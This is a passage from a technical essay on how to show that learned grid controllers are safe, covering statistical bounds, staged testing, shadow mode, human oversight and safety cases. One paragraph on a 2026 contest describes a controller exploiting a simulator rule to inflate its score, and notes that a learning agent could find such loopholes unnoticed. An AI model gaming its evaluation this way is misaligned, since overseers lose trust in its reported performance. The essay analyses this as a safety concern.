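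The third remedy is to add real events to the training scenarios, which was part of the design that Glavic and colleagues recommended. A controller can then practise on the conditions of 1996 or April 2025 thousands of times. But a recording of an event shows only what followed from the actions people took, so when the controller tries something else, the model has to simulate the result. Past events also cannot prepare a controller for a new kind of failure unless it resembles an old one.

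### Whether only live exploration can close the gap

These remedies all leave some errors. The best objection to relying on substitutes is therefore that only the real grid contains all of the real physics, so a controller must eventually explore on it. Glavic and colleagues thought safe learning on the real system would be particularly important where phenomena are hard to model and reproduce in simulation.

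The objection is right that a simulator cannot reveal what its designers left out, but the real grid can reveal it without an exploring controller. Lightning, equipment failures, routine switching and approved tests all produce responses that engineers can compare with a model. In 1996, a sagging line and faulty generator protection exposed the errors, and instruments recorded the result. To learn this, an exploring agent would have had to bring the grid close to the same collapse. On ordinary days, its trials would mostly have confirmed the model's correct predictions.

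An event also provides more information when engineers use it to correct a model. After one outage, Kosterev and colleagues could fix five parts of the model, and anyone could then use it to simulate actions nobody had taken that afternoon. A reinforcement-learning agent in control at the time would have received one very bad reward and little indication of which of its earlier actions had contributed to the outage.

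Waiting for accidents is slow, however, and leaves the choice of experiment to chance. Engineers can do better by looking for a small, safe test for which two plausible models predict different results. If one predicts 9% damping and the other 6%, a probing signal can show which is closer. A learning program could search for such tests and propose them to the system operator, who could study each one before deciding whether to run it.

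Some disagreements will appear only when the grid is near collapse, where no safe test can resolve them. Live exploration could resolve them, but only by taking the risk the operator wants to avoid. Until an accidental disturbance provides the missing measurement, the operator can limit the controller to conditions where the models have proved reliable and leave the rest to dispatchers and conventional controls. The dispatchers would have to use the same uncertain models, but they would not experiment during an emergency.

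## Where evidence of safety can come from

Before an operator installs a trained policy, someone has to show that it fails rarely enough with learning switched off. This is a separate task from training, because a policy that caused many simulated blackouts in training can still turn out well, and one that never failed may have met only easy conditions. Running the finished controller on the real grid and counting its failures would give the most direct evidence, but serious failures are so rare that this would take decades.

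### The rule of three

Suppose a controller has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n trials without a failure, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

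A short test record can prove little about safety. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* ran 20 episodes with a forced line outage. Even if a controller had survived all 20, its true failure rate could still be about 15%.

If failures arrive at a steady rate λ, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT), and the bound on λ is about 3/T. Showing that a controller causes at most one major event in ten years therefore takes about 30 failure-free years, or about 47 years in total if one event occurs. That target is lenient compared with some of the earlier break-even estimates, which were as low as one blackout in 160 years. Showing that a controller meets that rate would take 480 failure-free years.

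A company could test a feeder controller on many similar feeders at once and combine the records. A hundred feeders accumulate 30 feeder-years in less than four months. But if a failure depends on the grid's frequency, the 100 feeders count as roughly one trial, because they all share the same frequency. Transmission grids are few and differ from one another, so their records are harder to combine.

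The clean years must also include the conditions that matter. In the earlier example of a utility with ten years of records, one line was heavily loaded in only about 44 episodes. A controller that handled all 44 could still fail in about 7% of such episodes.

### The limits of statistical proof

Engineers faced this problem long before learning controllers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that is allowed to fail in at most one of a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

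Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean record. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 30 years without a failure, the chance of another ten without one is 75%, and the chance of another 30 is only 50%. Strong prior evidence would improve these odds, but the operating record can't supply it. In one example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins.

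Butler and Finelli found one exception, which is that a system needs much less testing time if it receives inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. A grid controller that decides every five minutes is such a system, since Pan and colleagues' simulator ran more than 1,100 years of grid time in under nine minutes. Thirty failure-free years are easy to collect in a simulator, but they bound the failure rate only on the simulated grid. Littlewood and Strigini warn that such predictions hold only if test conditions resemble those in service.

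### How further learning weakens the record

The rule of three assumes that the failure probability p stays the same. If a controller updates its policy every week, each version runs for at most one week. A week without failures gives an upper bound of three failures a week, or 156 a year, which is too high to be useful evidence of safety.

Earlier versions may still provide some evidence, but it is hard to know how much. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar case, in which a programmer fixes a fault and may introduce a new one, with no limit to how much worse it could be. The only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by it. A learned update can also change a policy's behaviour in situations unrelated to the data that prompted it.

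A small test of each update can mislead. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) let their controller switch to alternative settings that did significantly better on ten scenarios. The controller accepted one alternative that scored 16.5 points higher. On 208 new scenarios, the validation score rose by only 0.78 points, within the noise. When they repeated the comparison for the final test, the same alternative scored 4.2 points lower.

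Operators can limit the problem by separating what learns from what stays fixed. If a controller may only choose among five voltage settings that engineers have shown to be safe, the evidence for those settings remains valid however the policy changes. Where safety depends on the policy, the operator has to freeze each new version and test it before release. Glavic and colleagues' design allows this because it separates the module that learns from the one that acts on the grid.

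### A sequence of tests

If live operation cannot prove that a controller is safe, the operator has to build confidence from several weaker kinds of evidence. The operator can sensibly start with tests that cannot hurt anyone.

| Stage | What the controller's actions affect | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated contingencies | A simulated grid | A blackout that doing nothing would have avoided, or success that depends on a quirk of the simulator |
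| Replay of recorded disturbances | A simulated grid, from the first action onwards | A first action that makes the disturbance worse, or a model that cannot reproduce the recording |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real devices connected to a simulated grid | An unsafe action after a late, missing or false message |
| Shadow mode | Nothing | A proposal that would have broken the N-1 criterion |
| Advice to a human operator | The real grid, if the operator agrees | A grid response outside the predicted range, or operators who approve bad advice in a drill |
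| Limited automatic authority | The real grid, within fixed limits | An action outside the limits, or a fallback that does not work |

After a stop, engineers would find the cause and change the controller or the model. The changed version should then start again from simulation because, like a learned update, it needs new tests.

### Simulated contingencies

Only simulation can supply large numbers of emergencies. If a controller handled 30,000 independently drawn emergencies without a blackout, the upper bound on its failure rate would be one in 10,000. Engineers can also test contingencies systematically. A grid with 186 lines has 186 single outages and 17,205 possible pairs, and a computer can try them all in many states of the grid.

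The value of a good result depends on how the simulator generates emergencies, as a 2026 contest showed. Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered the AI4RealNet challenge, the latest in a series of simulated contests that RTE began. Their controller, which combines optimization with short simulated look-aheads, completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios in the final test on a 118-bus grid. In 2022, Viebahn and colleagues reported that even the best agents failed in more than 30% of test scenarios, although the contests differ in difficulty.

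Part of the 2026 result came from a rule of the contest. A simulated opponent attacked lines from a list of 22, divided among three regions, and cancelled an attack if any listed line in that region was already out of service. The controller therefore kept one line in each region disconnected. In 764 separate runs, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706. On a real grid, lightning can strike a region where a line is already out, and the disconnected lines would have left less margin for the next fault.

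Krame Kadurha and colleagues designed this trick deliberately and explain it openly. A learning agent could find a similar loophole by trial and error, and its designers might see only a better score. The learned components the team tried brought no detectable benefit, so the result is also weak evidence for learning. The final test scenarios were new to the controller, but even a perfect score on them would not have shown how it handles sudden attacks on the other 164 lines.

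### Recorded disturbances and real equipment

Recordings of past disturbances include measurement errors, missing data and physics that the simulator may lack. Engineers should keep some of these recordings out of training and use them to test the controller. They first run the grid model without the controller to see whether it reproduces the recording. If it does not, as happened with the western model after August 1996, they have learned something about the model but cannot yet judge the controller.

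If the model passes, the controller receives the recorded measurements until it takes its first action, after which the model has to take over. Replay is much better at exposing a bad controller than at confirming a good one, partly because recordings of serious disturbances are scarce. A controller that coped with all ten recorded disturbances it was tested on could still fail in about a quarter of similar events.

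Hardware-in-the-loop tests add the controller's own computer, real inverters or relays, and communication delays to a simulation. Suppose a controller orders a power plant to cut its output by 50 MW to relieve a line, but the message is delayed. Five minutes later the line is still overloaded, so the controller sends the same order again. When both messages arrive, the plant cuts its output by 100 MW, and a different line may overload. A simulator that carries out every command immediately would not show this failure.

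*Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems* (Giraud, Bonhomme and Rahmoun, 2026) describes two RTE test platforms that connect a grid simulator to simulators of the remote-control network and the controller. Engineers can disturb communications and see how this affects congestion control. The platforms are all software, so they are a useful step before tests with physical devices. Neither the software tests nor the tests with physical devices can reveal errors in the model of the surrounding grid.

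### Shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, the controller runs on live measurements, but its actions are recorded and not carried out. Engineers can see whether it keeps working when a sensor fails or data arrive out of order. They can also compare its proposals with what the dispatchers did, and study any that look dangerous. A few months of live data will include ordinary maintenance work and bad forecasts that a simulator's designers may not have thought of.

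Shadow mode's weakness is that the grid never responds to the controller's actions. Suppose a controller regulates the voltage on a feeder, but each correction has 2.5 times the effect that the controller calculates. If the voltage is 4 volts too high, the first correction leaves it 6 volts too low. The next leaves it 9 volts too high, and the swings grow until equipment trips. In shadow mode, the first correction is never applied, so the log contains only a proposal to lower the voltage by 4 volts, which a reviewer would approve.

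Shadow mode has a related problem with plans that take several steps. The TenneT agent needed to change two or three substations. If it had run in shadow mode, the dispatchers would have dealt with the overload in their own way after its first proposal, and its next proposal would have started from the grid as they had left it. The layout the agent was working towards would never have existed, so nobody would have seen what the agent did there.

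Engineers can simulate what the controller's proposals would have done, but this reintroduces the model's errors. They can also look for cases in which a dispatcher happened to take the action the controller proposed, and compare the grid's response with the prediction. Most of those cases will involve familiar actions, which need testing least. Years in shadow mode therefore don't count towards the 30 failure-free years, however good the proposals look.

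### Advice to a human operator

When a controller advises operators, they act on some of its proposals and the grid responds. TenneT's GridOptions tool is the best-documented example, although it uses search and optimization instead of a policy learned by trial and error. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a control room. Human operators remain fully in control.

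Each evening, the tool described in *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) screens possible next-day layouts of nine substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. It selects about 20 to 30 plans and checks them, including after contingencies, with the power-flow program that TenneT uses in its operations. Operators can compare these plans with their own and choose one. In the calculations, the tool's plans were significantly better than both the unchanged grid and the operators' known strategies.

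A project with all four German transmission operators also had people assess an optimizer's proposals. Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke (2026) report in *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization* that all seven solutions discussed with operators passed a first assessment and a detailed power-flow check. This is encouraging, but seven successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%, and the researchers had selected the solutions beforehand.

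How well a person can check a proposal depends on the time and tools available. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports that choosing a layout by hand typically takes about 45 minutes in Germany, and that Belgian operators aim for less than 30. A computer's proposals would have to arrive within 15 minutes. They would also need checks for short-circuit currents and dynamic stability, which the paper leaves to the system operators. In Great Britain, NESO found that existing programs for detailed power-flow optimization are still too slow to use during the day, and that their minimal interfaces make them less effective in a control room.

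Simpler plans are easier to check. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of switching actions as an objective, alongside the worst line loading after a contingency.

A good record at this stage covers only the advice that operators accepted. Suppose they accept 80 of 100 proposals, and none of the 80 causes trouble. The upper bound on the rate of trouble from accepted advice is about 4%. But if the controller later acts automatically, it will also carry out proposals like the 20 that operators rejected. Operators may also check less carefully once the advice has been right for months. A manager could test this in a training simulator by including a few bad proposals and counting how many the operators accept.

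### Limited authority with a fallback

RTE already gives an automatic controller limited authority over parts of its 63- and 90-kilovolt grid. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes the controller, which covers about ten substations and acts within seconds. It uses a model to choose corrective actions and follows targets set by the control centre. Protection equipment in each substation remains the last resort. NAZA isn't a learned controller, but a learned one could occupy the same place between the control centre and the protection equipment.

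This arrangement greatly reduces the operating time needed to show that the system is safe. Suppose a controller runs for three years without a dangerous action, which puts the upper bound on the rate of such actions at one a year. Engineers also test an independent fallback 300 times in a laboratory without a failure, which puts its upper bound at one failure in 100 attempts. Together, these results suggest at most about one uncontained failure in 100 years. Showing this from operation alone would take 300 years without an uncontained failure.

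The calculation works only if the controller and the fallback fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder than others. A heavily loaded grid is hard for both a controller and its fallback. If the fallback fails half the time under the conditions where the controller makes mistakes, the bound is one uncontained failure every two years. Engineers therefore have to test the fallback under those conditions, and it has to act before the damage spreads.

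Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need a lower risk have to add separate safety mechanisms. For a grid controller, these could be a hard limit on the power it can move and a simple device that disconnects it.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

A *safety case* is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence and assumptions behind each step. It needs a precise claim because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out, no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. "The controller is safe" is too vague to test. A usable claim might be that version 12 of a policy will cut off customers at most once in 100 years if it is allowed to move up to 5 MW between three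 batteries while the grid meets the N-1 criterion.

Each part of that claim needs its own support. A power-flow study could show that no movement of 5 MW overloads a line. Hardware tests could show that the limit still works when communications fail, and shadow mode could show that the controller detects when the grid is outside the permitted conditions. The argument should also include who will withdraw the controller's authority if an assumption stops being true, for instance after a new solar park connects.

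Doubt about a safety argument can matter more than the failure rate it supports. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that safety claims are rarely certain, so a safety case should treat confidence in them formally. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a controller fails in at most one emergency in 10,000. If they know nothing about how it would behave if they are wrong, they have to allow that it might always fail. Their cautious estimate of the failure probability is then about 1%, 100 times the figure they set out to support.

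Using the same simulator at several stages creates this kind of doubt. Suppose simulation, replay and hardware tests each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If the tests were independent, all three would miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that their common grid model lacks the physics behind the flaw, all three will miss it at least 5% of the time. GridOptions' final check has this limitation too, because it relies on TenneT's operational grid models.

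Measurements from the real grid help to break this dependence. If the grid's response to a probing test or an accidental disturbance matches the model's prediction, that supports every stage that uses the model. Even then, Littlewood and Strigini expect combining several kinds of evidence to raise confidence somewhat but not dramatically. An operator can therefore make a smaller claim, such as one covering 5 MW instead of 500 MW.

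### Would human operators pass?

One objection is that human dispatchers do not have to complete 30 failure-free years under observation before they may switch a line, even though they can make serious mistakes, as those at Landesbergen did. Holding learning controllers to a stricter standard than people and ordinary automation could lead operators to reject a controller that would have made the grid safer.

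Human operators do go through something like the staged sequence, although the objection is right about the 30 years. They study the grid, pass examinations (certification is compulsory for some control-room positions in North America), practise emergencies on a simulator and work beside experienced colleagues before they take charge. No single step proves that an operator is safe. Employers can rely on new operators partly because many people have already done the same job after similar training.

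Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of evidence. If we knew nothing about a method beforehand and it has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 99.9% for a training programme that has produced 1,000 competent dispatchers, but 86% for a company that has built five good learning controllers. The 86% applies only if the next controller is similar to the first five.

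Differences between people also limit the damage from their mistakes, because two dispatchers are unlikely to misread a situation in the same way, whereas 50 copies of a policy will all make the same mistake. A dispatcher who sees that something looks wrong can call a neighbouring control room, but colleagues often share the same false assumptions, and nobody can notice a problem and make a call in two seconds.

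Conventional automation is easier to qualify when it is simple. A basic relay compares one measured current with one threshold, so engineers can test it just above and just below the threshold and infer how it behaves elsewhere. They cannot do this with a neural network that uses thousands of measurements, because a small change in some combination of inputs may change its action.

Complex conventional software has much the same problem, and Littlewood and Strigini were writing about ordinary programs. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level. But it acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. A utility that wants to replace operators' judgement with a large conventional program should therefore face many of the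 same questions.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on what the controller would replace. Littlewood and Strigini use robotic surgery to illustrate that even a moderately dependable machine may reduce risk where human performance is known to be failure-prone. Dispatchers, however, already do routine switching on a transmission grid with very few serious failures, so it would take strong evidence just to show that a new controller was no worse.

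Learning controllers compare better with human operators on tasks that people cannot do in time. Nobody could have connected Spain's remaining shunt reactors by hand in the last 38 seconds before the April 2025 collapse. A controller that connected them correctly nine times out of ten could have been a large improvement, if its mistakes on ordinary days did little harm.
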